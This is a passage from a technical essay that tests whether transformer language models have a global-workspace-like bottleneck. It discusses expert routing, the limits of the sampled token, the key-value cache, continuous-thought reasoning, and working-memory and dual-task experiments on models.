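The important neurons for a subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. On average, 13–23% of the experts contained 66–83% of the neurons selected for a given subject and no other, and the router sent more of that subject's tokens to those experts. This explains how one study can find that routing depends on subject while another finds no expert specialized in medicine. Workspace theory requires modules that do sophisticated work of their own, and individual experts don't correspond well to such modules.

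### A few experts with much of the work

Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for experts that dominate routing regardless of subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice test into nine areas and recorded router weights in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the layers they reported in detail, two to five experts ranked near the top for almost all areas and together received 30% to 70.5% of the weight. They call such a group a standing committee.

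Blocking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 36%. There was no comparison test that blocked an equal number of other experts, so some of the damage could come from removing any heavily used part of the network.

Another reason for caution is that the routing weights were normally recorded only at the last token of each question. If the questions end in the same way, the router receives similar vectors there whatever the subject, so it would be expected to choose the same experts. A few experts could then dominate at that position even if all the experts were used evenly over whole texts. The committee also changed with k, the number of experts allowed. In OLMoE, only 39% of its members remained when k fell from eight to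 six, and fewer than 30% remained when k rose to 12.

Even a firmly established committee would be a group of frequently used processors. Workspace theory predicts that the contents of the workspace change from moment to moment, and it doesn't require the same specialists to produce most of them.

### Competing before the work is done

Expert routing works like a hospital receptionist who reads each patient's notes and sends the patient to two of 128 doctors. In a workspace, all the doctors would examine the patient, and the most important finding would then go to the whole staff.

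This difference affects whether the loser produces a result. In the experiment by Marti and colleagues, the brain processed a letter for about 350 milliseconds even when the person then failed to report it, so the losing content existed but didn't reach the later stages. An expert that the router passes over produces no result. Researchers can run it anyway to see what it would have added, but the model can't use that information.

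The router has to predict which experts will be useful before any of them has run, and it can be wrong. *GW-MoE* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied tokens for which the router scored all the experts nearly equally. In the last layer of the open model JetMoE-8B, choosing experts at random for these tokens gave better results on three tasks than following the router. Random choices for the same proportion of ordinary tokens made the results worse.

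One paper compares experts to workspace modules but notes that the standard design has "no component similar to the global workspace". It proposes sending tokens with no clear winner among the experts to all of them during fine-tuning, so that any expert can handle such tokens later. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 27.2% with this method, compared with 26.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper calls this a broadcast, but a workspace broadcasts the content that has won the competition, not content without a clear winner.

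Other networks follow the theory's order more closely. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), specialists first compete to write to a shared memory, the few with the highest scores update it, and then all the specialists read from it. *A neural model for multi-expert architectures* gives each expert an extra output that competes with those of the others, so an expert's processing helps determine whether its answer is passed on. In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, the choice of experts never depends on their outputs.

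### The router as a way of mobilising specialists

The analogy works better if the residual stream is the workspace and the experts don't compete to enter it. The router could then be the mechanism by which the stream's contents mobilise some specialists and suppress others, as workspace neurons do in the 1998 model. The choice of experts depends on what the stream currently holds, as state-dependent selection requires, and the experts' results return to the stream, where later layers can read them.

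Routing is also more centralised than attention. If the example model had an expert router in every layer, there would be 32 routing contests per token, compared with 1,024 across its attention heads. Each routing contest would cover all the experts in its layer.

One objection to the analogy is that in workspace theory a broadcast reaches every module, and each can process the content in its own way, whereas unselected experts receive nothing. Defenders can reply that each row of the router's matrix acts as a detector for one expert, so every expert is in effect compared with the contents of the stream, and the best matches are run. This reasonably describes the first step, but for most experts the comparison produces only a single number, and they never process the content itself.

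*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues instead that no limited workspace admits a content and broadcasts it back to separate modules, because the experts share one space of representations and a router picks them for each token. The shared space isn't a problem in itself, since Dehaene and Naccache don't require a separate place for workspace contents. The lack of a capacity limit is more serious. Even if the residual stream is the workspace, the router only controls which experts process its contents and doesn't restrict how many contents the stream holds.

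### Limited processing and unlimited contents

The small number of active experts does not show that routing satisfies scarcity, because the test counts contents, and each expert's output is a vector as wide as the stream, which can carry many features at once. OLMoE chooses eight experts in each of its 16 layers, so 128 expert outputs enter the stream for every token. The unselected experts also produce no results, so the layer has no surplus to keep out.

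Competition is stronger among experts than anywhere in attention. The number of selected experts, k, is fixed, so one expert can be added only if another is dropped, and there is no attention sink to give up weight instead. But the information the experts process need not compete. Two selected experts may add related information, and a feature that a rejected expert would have processed remains in the residual stream for the next layer.

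Routing is most like the theory in that entry is all-or-none. In the example with four experts, the third has a score of 0.5 and contributes nothing. If the softmax comes after the selection, raising that score to 0.99 has no effect, but at 1.01 the third expert replaces the second and its weight jumps from zero to 0.27. An experimenter who gradually strengthened a content in the stream could therefore see a sudden change in the layer's output. This would look like ignition, but it would result from the cut-off for selecting experts, without any self-amplification, and the content that triggered it would already have been in the stream.

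The router is a shared gate only for the experts of one layer at one position. It doesn't control the attention heads, and the next layer's router selects experts afresh with different weights. An experimenter could test for a wider gate much as with attention heads, by forcing one router to select a particular expert and checking whether later routing, report and reasoning all shift toward the same content. A change in later routing alone wouldn't be enough to show a wider gate, because the forced expert alters the residual stream that later routers read and so would change their selections to some extent anyway.

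## The single sampled token as a bottleneck

An expert router chooses which experts run but does not restrict what the residual stream contains. Sampling does, because the residual stream at the next position starts from the embedding of a single token. This is the narrowest point in a transformer, but much of what the model has computed still reaches later positions through attention.

### Seventeen bits per step

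A realistic vocabulary size for a current model is 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. The example model's residual stream takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as much.

The second figure describes storage. The usable information is much smaller, because many slightly different vectors have the same effect on the components that read them. The network also computes the stream from the text, so the stream can't have more distinct values than there are possible texts. After three tokens there are at most 2⁵¹ possible texts, so the whole vector can carry at most 51 bits. The text would have to be about 3,900 tokens long before there could be enough possible texts to fill the vector.

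The 17 bits are also a maximum, which a token reaches only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Entropy measures the actual uncertainty of the choice, and is zero if one token is certain and one bit if only two tokens are possible and equally likely. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. It was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. Even if these figures use natural logarithms and so would be larger in bits, the entropy was below one bit for four tokens in five. Code can be even more predictable. According to *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), the average entropy for gpt-oss-120b was 0.058 when it wrote GPU programs in CUDA.

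Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave models documents written by people. The models' uncertainty kept falling as they read more of a document, up to about 10,000 characters, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost certain. If this happens because the models gradually infer the kind of text, the remaining uncertainty must be less than half a bit per character, or about 2.4 bits for an average token of 4.79 characters.

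These measurements show how much information a token adds for an observer who already knows the model's final probabilities, but the early layers at the next position have no access to those probabilities. Suppose a model has multiplied two numbers and assigns probability 1 to 7 as the next digit. The entropy is zero, but the early layers could not have computed the digit, so the token gives them new information. The entropy therefore understates how much information a token can carry back to the start of the network, and 17 bits remains the upper limit.

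### Limits on the probabilities

The output layer imposes a separate limit before sampling. It computes 131,072 scores from 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. If the stream held only one number, h, each token's score would be a single weight times h. If "red", "green" and "blue" have weights of 2, 1 and −1, "red" scores highest when h is positive and "blue" when h is negative, so "green" can never come first.

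Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) described this limit for language models in general in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The logarithms of the true probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states the resulting theorem that if the rank exceeds the model's width by more than one, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context. Yang and colleagues improved predictions by mixing several softmaxes, but most transformers still use one.

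Later results suggest that the limit is mild at current widths. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. If the tokens' directions are spread around a circle, for example, a vector can point at any one of them. It can't favour two tokens on opposite sides and exclude those between, so splitting the probability takes more dimensions. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) showed in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a model needs a width of 2k to represent every even split among k tokens. A width of 4,096 is therefore enough for 2,048 tokens in the ideal case, and for fewer if the network can't produce exactly the right vectors.

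Experiments with real text suggest the same thing. In *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), restricting the output layer made predictions noticeably worse only below about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared the probabilities from a model of width 2,560 with the best that any output layer of that width could give. An output layer of that width could match the measured next-token frequencies quite well, but the trained model didn't match them as closely as its width allowed.

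The output layer may do more harm during training. Corrections to the scores must pass back through it to reach the rest of the network, and Godey and Artzi found that the corrections lose 95–99% of their size there. They trained eight models with the same transformer layers but output layers restricted to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest output layer reached the narrowest one's final error about 16 times as fast. In another experiment, a network 576 numbers wide had to learn a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. It learned the language easily with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 symbols, although two dimensions are enough to express the solution.

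The output layer limits which combinations of probabilities a model can express and how quickly the model learns them. These limits don't make the layer a workspace, because it doesn't select one content or remove any content from the residual stream.

### The cache as a bypass

If the token were the only link between positions, everything that a model had worked out but not written would be lost at each step. The key-value cache prevents this. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and layer 15 at "is" has added both Paris and the Seine to the stream. This is what happens next:

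1. Layer 16 computes keys and values from the stream at "is", and the program stores them in the cache.
2. The model finishes the pass, and the program samples "Paris".
3. At the new position, "Paris", layer 16 compares its query with the stored keys.
4. If a head gives "is" a high weight, it copies information about the Seine to the new position.

The word "Seine" has not appeared in the text, but its content has reached the next position. The example model's cache entries for one position take up about 4.2 million bits, while the token takes up 17. The larger figure is again a measure of storage, and each head reads only a small part of what is stored, but the channel can clearly carry much more than one word.

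Information can also move up through layers and across to later positions in any order. With ten steps of each kind, there are 184,756 possible orders, even without counting attention heads that jump several positions at once. If an experimenter blocks one route, the same content may therefore arrive by another.

The bypass doesn't depend on caching, because the attention heads read the same earlier results whether the program cached them or recomputed them.

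### From the last layers back to the first

The bypass is limited because each layer reads only its own cache entries. If layer 30 writes a result to the stream, at most two layers remain to process it, even a thousand positions later.

A calculation that never passes through a sampled token can therefore use at most 32 successive layers in the example model, however long the text is. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can then process that result through all 32 layers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier theoretical work that explains part of the benefit of written reasoning this way: the loop from output to input makes the network effectively deeper.

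Each sampled token carries at most 17 bits from late layers to early ones, though a model can send a longer result over several steps.

### Feeding back a vector

Hao and colleagues developed a method called Coconut that removes the bottleneck at certain steps. At these steps, the program skips sampling and uses the final layer's output vector, which they call a continuous thought, as the next input. This gives the early layers direct access to everything the late layers left in the residual stream.

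They started with GPT-2, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on examples of reasoning written out in steps. At each stage of training, they replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts. They tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. In the harder set, ProsQA, the model must find a path through a network of statements such as "every dax is a wug".

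For comparison, they used the same stages of training with a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought, or with nothing in its place. A pause token gives the model extra positions for computation but brings no results back from the late layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
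| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens, same stages | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Neither, same stages | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On ProsQA, continuous thoughts beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but pause tokens did practically as well, so the staged training accounts for nearly all the gain. GSM8k gives better evidence that the wider channel helps, since continuous thoughts scored ten points higher than pause tokens there.

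Written reasoning was still nearly nine points better on GSM8k. It used about 25 tokens per problem, which can carry at most about 390 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Six continuous thoughts take up nearly 74,000 bits. Training also differed, because the model trained on written reasoning had every step to learn from. But the comparison shows that a narrow channel with more steps can be more useful than a wide one with fewer.

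### Several candidates at once

A vector could also carry several possible next steps, whereas a token commits the model to one. To look for this, Hao and colleagues made Coconut continue in words after its first or second thought. In one puzzle, the most likely continuation after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second thought, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a step on a different branch. They interpreted this as a search that keeps several branches open and gradually eliminates the wrong ones.

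There are theoretical reasons to expect continuous thoughts to have an advantage over written tokens. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that decides which of two points can be reached in a network of n points. It uses as many continuous thoughts as the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points. The best known method with written tokens takes on the order of n² steps. Nobody had proved that written tokens need that many, so the true gap may be smaller.

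In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether trained models use this ability. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other language models with the Coconut method. Removing the thoughts then lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first thought, so the models had apparently found it while reading the question.

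In small networks trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA, by contrast, the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next step and some to the alternatives. A two-layer network 768 numbers wide averaged 96.0% accuracy with the thoughts and 30.9% without them. A network with about as many parameters, but 12 layers and only 320 numbers wide, scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. Carrying several candidates therefore seems to depend on width as well as training.

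Other results are mixed. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), the thoughts of a specially trained model supported three or four chains of reasoning on average for school mathematics problems, but this doesn't prove that the answer depends on all of them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues from a chess model that the benefit comes from how training changes the weights, rather than from the thoughts serving as a scratchpad. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) returns to discrete symbols, using a new vocabulary built from images of written reasoning. This method beat earlier continuous ones on five benchmarks. So far, widening the channel has not brought the large, general improvement one would expect if the single token were the main limit on reasoning.

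### Selection by a random draw

Suppose the network assigns final probabilities of 0.6 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "Lyon", and the program randomly draws "Lyon". This looks unlike a competition that the strongest content wins, because the random draw selected the less probable token.

Chance alone doesn't rule out selection, however. In the experiment by Sergent and colleagues, people sometimes heard and sometimes missed the same vowel, played near the threshold of hearing. Random variation in the brain may decide close competitions too. But the brain's variation affects the competition while it is running, whereas a sampler acts after the network has finished. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the choice still happens afterwards.

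The draw can also be useful. Wang and colleagues found that the most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in different directions. Making the draw less random at these points reduced accuracy much more than doing so elsewhere. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, written reasoning also still works better than continuous thoughts for problems where random attempts help find an approximate solution. Random draws also make training easier. A program can reward choices that led to a correct answer if it knows how probable each choice was, but a continuous vector comes with no such probability, as *SLPO* (2026) points out.

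A more serious difficulty is that tokens compete as words, even when they lead to the same content. If the answer could be "Paris" or "the city of Paris", then "Paris" and "the" compete to be the next token. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined uncertain tokens in a reasoning model, they found that the main candidates were prepositions or punctuation marks, not key entities. At most other tokens, one candidate is nearly certain, so there is hardly any competition.

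### A choice after the work

In the human recordings, responses to seen and unseen targets separate at around 270 milliseconds, and large parts of the brain then process the stimulus that won the competition. In a transformer, sampling comes after every layer has run, so the sampled token can't affect any of the processing at that position.

One can reply that a single forward pass is the wrong unit of time. The chosen token enters at the first layer, and every layer at every later position can use it. No other content in a transformer is so widely available. Gurnee and colleagues found that written reasoning reduces Claude's dependence on its J-space, so tokens can do some of the work of an internal stage.

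But a person who talks through a problem aloud also gets information back one word at a time, by hearing it. Workspace theorists treat speech as a result of access, not as access itself. People can think of a name and use it to choose what to do without ever saying it. If the sampled token were the workspace, a transformer couldn't use information this way without writing it, but the cache makes such use at least possible.

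Some of the narrowing happens before a token is sampled. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, an equal mixture of several tokens as its input. When they decoded each layer's state into the output vocabulary, the model's uncertainty fell sharply in the final layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. This didn't happen in the same network with random weights, and the effect grew gradually during training, so the model learns to commit to one token. But it does so near the top, where few layers remain to use the result. The measurement would miss alternatives that the residual stream holds in a form the output layer doesn't express.

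### One at a time into a growing text

The sampler lets only one token enter the text per step, but it doesn't limit how many accumulate there. After 1,000 steps, attention heads can still read all 1,000 positions. The test of scarcity concerns how much a stage holds at once, so admitting only one token per step is not enough to pass it.

Only one token can be chosen at each step, so choosing "Paris" excludes every other token at that step. The contents that tokens express compete only weakly, because information about Lyon may still be in the cache and the program can write "Lyon" at the next step.

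A token enters the context either completely or not at all. One with a probability of 0.3 enters on about 30% of draws and then counts as much as one that was certain, because its embedding doesn't depend on its probability. This resembles the way audibility ratings near the threshold of hearing fall into two groups. But the sampling program produces this sharp divide without any self-amplification, and would do so even if the network had assigned the probabilities at random.

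At all later positions, the early layers can use what deeper layers computed at an earlier position only through the token sampled there, but the middle and late layers can also use unwritten contents through attention. An experimenter could test how much this matters by adding a content to the middle layers at one position, preventing the model from writing it, and checking whether it still affects later answers and reasoning. If it does, the system as a whole isn't limited to what the sampled token carries.

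## How language models behave under memory load

If a language model has a stage with limited capacity, it should make more mistakes when it has to use more items at once. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such mistakes with memory tasks designed for people. When a model fails, its attention heads can still read the items, so it must have failed to find or use them rather than lost them.

### Letters one, two and three steps back

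In the n-back task, a participant sees letters one at a time and reports whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In the sequence r, t, r, the last letter is a match in the 2-back task but not in the 1-back task. People usually do much worse once n reaches 3.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5. For each n from 1 to 3, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each. They measured performance with d′, which compares correct reports of a match with false alarms:

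d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and one that labels 69% of the matches and 31% of the non-matches as matches has a d′ of about 1. Gong and colleagues took a d′ of about 1 as the sign that a model had reached its capacity. GPT-3.5 fell to that level at n = 3, even with feedback after each letter or step-by-step reasoning. Gong and colleagues called its limit strikingly similar to that of people. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond n = 3 because of the cost.

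### Models that did a different task

A low score could also mean that a model misunderstood the instructions. To check this, Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the letter they were comparing with, in answers such as "k and a are different". The named letter is better evidence than the judgment of "same" or "different", because a model that always answered "different" would be right for two-thirds of the letters.

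In the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter only 9% of the time. It nearly always named the letter one step back, so it was doing the 1-back task accurately. Practice rounds with feedback didn't correct this. Gemma 2 27B started with the right task but drifted towards the 1-back task about halfway through a sequence. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back errors into its earlier answers, it became more likely to make more of them. GPT-3.5 belonged to the same middle group and named the correct letter 51% of the time in the 2-back task and 43% in the 3-back task.

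Llama 3.1 70B scored 99% and 93% on those two tasks. It still named the correct letter 57% of the time in the 10-back task, and 72% after seeing worked examples of the easier versions. The limit of three therefore applied to GPT-3.5, not to transformers in general. However, Llama's accuracy declined as n grew. The test was also easier in one respect, because the model wrote each letter down before judging it and so didn't have to find and compare the letters in a single step.

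### Finding a letter and using it

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained small transformers only on n-back sequences, so misunderstood instructions can't explain the errors. For each n from 1 to 6, they trained 50 networks with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part. As n rose, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out. Within a sequence, the networks were also more accurate at positions where they gave more weight to the correct letter. Gong and Zhang suggested that diffuse attention causes the limit. But most of the networks with two layers or more than one head were over 95% accurate, and their accuracy fell only slightly as n rose.

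*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this explanation in 15 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The models had to answer immediately, without naming a letter. Their median d′ fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6. Most errors involved lures, where the current letter matches one at a nearby but wrong distance. In the 2-back task, the models accepted 79% of lures one step away from the target and 4% of other non-matches. In 76 of 90 cases, the answers fitted the intended n better than any other, so the models had mostly not drifted to an easier task.

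Gong then examined the attention heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a true match, these heads had usually attended to the right letter, attending elsewhere on only 16% of misses at n = 2 and 7–8% at n = 3 and 4. When a model accepted a lure, the heads had nearly always attended to the lure. But a simple classifier could detect from the residual stream that the letter was in the wrong place, so the information was there and the model didn't use it.

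Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Gong also weakened the residual-stream directions that encode letter identity, at every earlier position except the target. This raised d′ by a median of 0.60, while removing random directions had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, weakening the letter directions raised 3-back performance from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's normal 2-back performance. This intervention requires knowing the target, so it tests the cause but is not a practical remedy.

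These results suggest that most of the difficulty comes from overlap between similar contents. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Hua-Dong Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had already found that models' representations of the letters overlap and that the models' errors favour recent letters. The items can compete in this way without a central stage, because they are all letters and models represent letters along much the same directions. Gong's study tested models from 2019 to 2024, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

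### Old values and shared features

Similar contents also interfere when a text keeps updating the same variable. Suppose a record gives a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 135, then 118, and the model has to report the latest value. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on such tasks. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of earlier values. For example, if going from four old values to eight lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, going from eight to 16 lowers it by about another ten. They found no minimum number of updates needed for interference and no point at which the decline levelled off.

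Psychologists distinguish proactive interference, in which old information disrupts memory for new, from retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory for old. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares the two in 39 models. Proactive interference was more damaging in every model, the reverse of the usual pattern when people learn pairs of items. Models that resisted one kind well didn't necessarily resist the other. If both kinds depended on the same limited store, one would expect a model that resisted one to resist the other too. Under proactive interference, models tended to report an early value, whereas under retroactive interference they more often failed to retrieve the right one.

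Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have a related problem with binding, or keeping track of which properties belong to which object. A red square beside a blue circle has the same four features as a blue square beside a red circle, so a list of features can't distinguish the two pictures. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell et al., 2024) used this problem to explain why models that describe complex photographs well may fail to count or locate a few simple shapes. People largely avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time. The models made errors like those people make when they see a picture only briefly.

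On this account, errors depend on both the number of objects and the number of features they share, so binding errors are poor evidence for a fixed number of slots. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced these errors to failures in a learned mechanism that labels objects by their location. A model may therefore fail with several objects because its labels are unreliable, even if it has room for all of them. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes a noticeable drop in performance in crowded scenes, but the studies it cites for this appeared between 2023 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

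### Several tasks in one pass

Other experiments show that models can do several tasks at once. A prompt can teach a task through examples, such as "France → Paris" for capitals or "Spain → Spanish" for languages. If the prompt mixes examples of both and ends with "Italy →", the model can give substantial probability to both "Rome" and "Italian". *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Zheyang Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports this ability in several families of models, and even in models trained on only one task at a time. Larger models could do more tasks in parallel, and their probabilities matched the mixture of examples more closely.

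This is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to settle on one task before it computes an answer. The probabilities come from a single pass through the network, so they can't be an average over trials in which it did one task or the other. Inside the models, the researchers found a mixture of the activity patterns that represent the individual tasks.

However, the result doesn't rule out a limited stage, because recalling a capital may be automatic for a language model and need no workspace. The model also doesn't have to report both answers or combine them. A stronger test would require it to use both answers in a further step, such as deciding whether the capital's name is longer than the language's.

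### Limits that written reasoning removes

Recent models handle many kinds of load much better than earlier ones, partly because they write out their reasoning. *CogniLoad* (2025) uses logic puzzles of adjustable length and estimates the length at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models, passed 300 on this measure. The small model Qwen3-1.7B didn't reach 50% accuracy even on puzzles of average length.

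Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how much reasoning helps with two tasks. In the first, models tracked four objects through a series of swaps. Turning reasoning on increased the number of swaps they could follow in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. In the second, models counted identical items, such as a row of the letter a separated by commas. Across 77 models with a reasoning setting, turning it on did not change the median count.

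Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what the model can write down. It can note where an object is and use the note later, but it can't tie a note such as "40 so far" to a particular place in a row of identical items. Among 205 models, the median counting limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. From the earliest to the latest release years, the median rose only 1.6-fold, while the length of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

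The memory limit seen in a model's behaviour depends on whether the model can use its own text as memory. Experiments that let the model reason in writing before answering measure the network and its notes together, so they may miss a bottleneck within a single forward pass. Experiments that require an immediate answer test for such a bottleneck more directly, but they also limit the number of layers the model can use in sequence.

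### Five explanations for the same errors

A fall in accuracy can come from at least five causes, and each would respond to a different change:

| Cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Crowded features | Weakening the competing contents |
| Diffuse attention | Sharpening the attention weights |
| Too few layers | Adding layers or writing out intermediate results |
| Training data | Giving more examples or a more familiar format |
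| Central bottleneck | Removing any other demanding task, even an unrelated one |

The n-back studies contain examples of the first four. Weak models needed a better grasp of the task, and Gong's pretrained models improved when he weakened competing letters. Adding a second layer and a residual stream to small networks trained from scratch eliminated the decline in performance as n grew. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can then compare the two. Without a second layer, the network has to make the comparison within its attention weights. One-layer networks declined less steeply when only the highest-scoring positions could receive weight, so the form of attention also matters, though its effect isn't simply a matter of sharpness.

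Different designs can also produce the same behaviour. Gong found that n-back performance declined with n in a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text and has no softmax attention. Theories of human reading hold that retrieving an earlier word takes effort, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and could make 144 retrievals at each word. To match the theories, *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) used a model with a single head. Human-like errors in a model with many heads don't show that it has the same limit on retrieval as people.

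Training can affect even a task as simple as counting. One model in Dai and Fan's study counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs. If the model kept counts in a general store, the choice of separator should not affect how far it can count.

### Two unrelated tasks

Behavioural experiments can test the fifth explanation. If it is right, two demanding tasks that need the same stage at the same time should interfere even when they share no content. Interference caused by overlap should shrink as the tasks become less alike.

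Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, added a second task to reasoning problems. Five open-weight models had to remember three words, count a keyword or do arithmetic as well as solve the main problem. The table shows the average percentage of main problems they solved:

| Main problem | No second task | Words | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
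| Word problems in mathematics | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Chains of statements | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

Most pairs of tasks interfered, but only slightly, and remembering three words did not hurt performance in mathematics. Mixing up the order of statements from different problems lowered accuracy in mathematics far more, from 89.5% to 55.1%, even without a second task. The second task also often made the prompt longer, and the baseline didn't include extra text of the same length.

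A formatting instruction can act as a second task too. According to *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), such instructions lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 6–10% in three models. The score of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 93% on single mathematics problems to 27% on chains of three with a formatting instruction. This comparison also changes the number of problems, so it can't show how much of the drop the instruction caused. The two tasks are also related, because the formatting applies to the answer the model is producing.

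Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used a better control. They inserted sums between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and then asked who had blended what. In one condition the model had to solve the sums, and in another it saw the same text but could ignore the sums. They measured the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the extra text alone explained the increase in this gap. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums widened the gap further in four of the six sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy.

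The most direct test comes from Dai and Fan, who had models do another task before counting. One task was to follow a chain of pointers from item to item, and two others were to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits. As controls, they used a grid with its answer printed in the prompt and a reading question. The table gives the average number of items each model could count, over five runs:

| Task before counting | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
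|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 |
| Grid with printed answer | 324 | 88 |
| Reading question | 367 | 85 |
| Pointer chain | 332 | 63 |
| Rule on a row | 387 | 87 |
| Rule on a grid | 291 | 84 |

Only the pointer chain in Claude Sonnet 5 clearly lowered the count below both controls. The grid rule may have done so in Gemini, but the result wasn't statistically distinguishable from the grid with a printed answer. The row rule seemed to reduce both models' counts by about 30% in single runs, but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated them. Claude's count was about the same under the grid rule as under the controls, but the model got the grid wrong in 35% of cases. A shared limit could impair either task, so these errors might come from doing both.

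A general bottleneck should make the same kinds of task interfere in both models, provided the tasks are equally demanding for each. Instead, the pointer chain interfered in one model, and the grid may have interfered in the other. Dai and Fan conclude that their evidence for a shared capacity is limited to one task per model and doesn't exclude other forms of interference. Claude also lost count at 63 in one run with the reading question, so the pointer chain may just trigger an existing weakness more reliably, rather than use up a shared resource. Controls are essential in such experiments because, in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they roughly halved the count even though they gave the model almost nothing to work out.

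Unlike the human experiments with a tone and a letter, none of these tests forces the two tasks to happen at once. In Dai and Fan's experiment, the model writes the answer to the other task before the count, so it can do some of the work for each task at a different token. An experimenter could come closer to the human design by asking for a single word that depends on both answers, allowing no written reasoning, and comparing the results with those from prompts that supply one of the answers.

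Even if unrelated tasks did interfere at a single token, the cause could be crowding in the residual stream rather than a stage that lets through only one content at a time. The pattern of errors would help to distinguish these explanations. Crowding should make both tasks slightly less accurate, whereas a one-at-a-time stage should leave one task intact on each trial and make the other fail.

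## Suppression and competition found by editing circuits

Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer under load whether one piece of content displaced another, so they change a single component inside the model and observe the effect on the rest. They have found many components that suppress particular content, and most of this suppression affects only the choice of the next word.

### Removing and replacing parts

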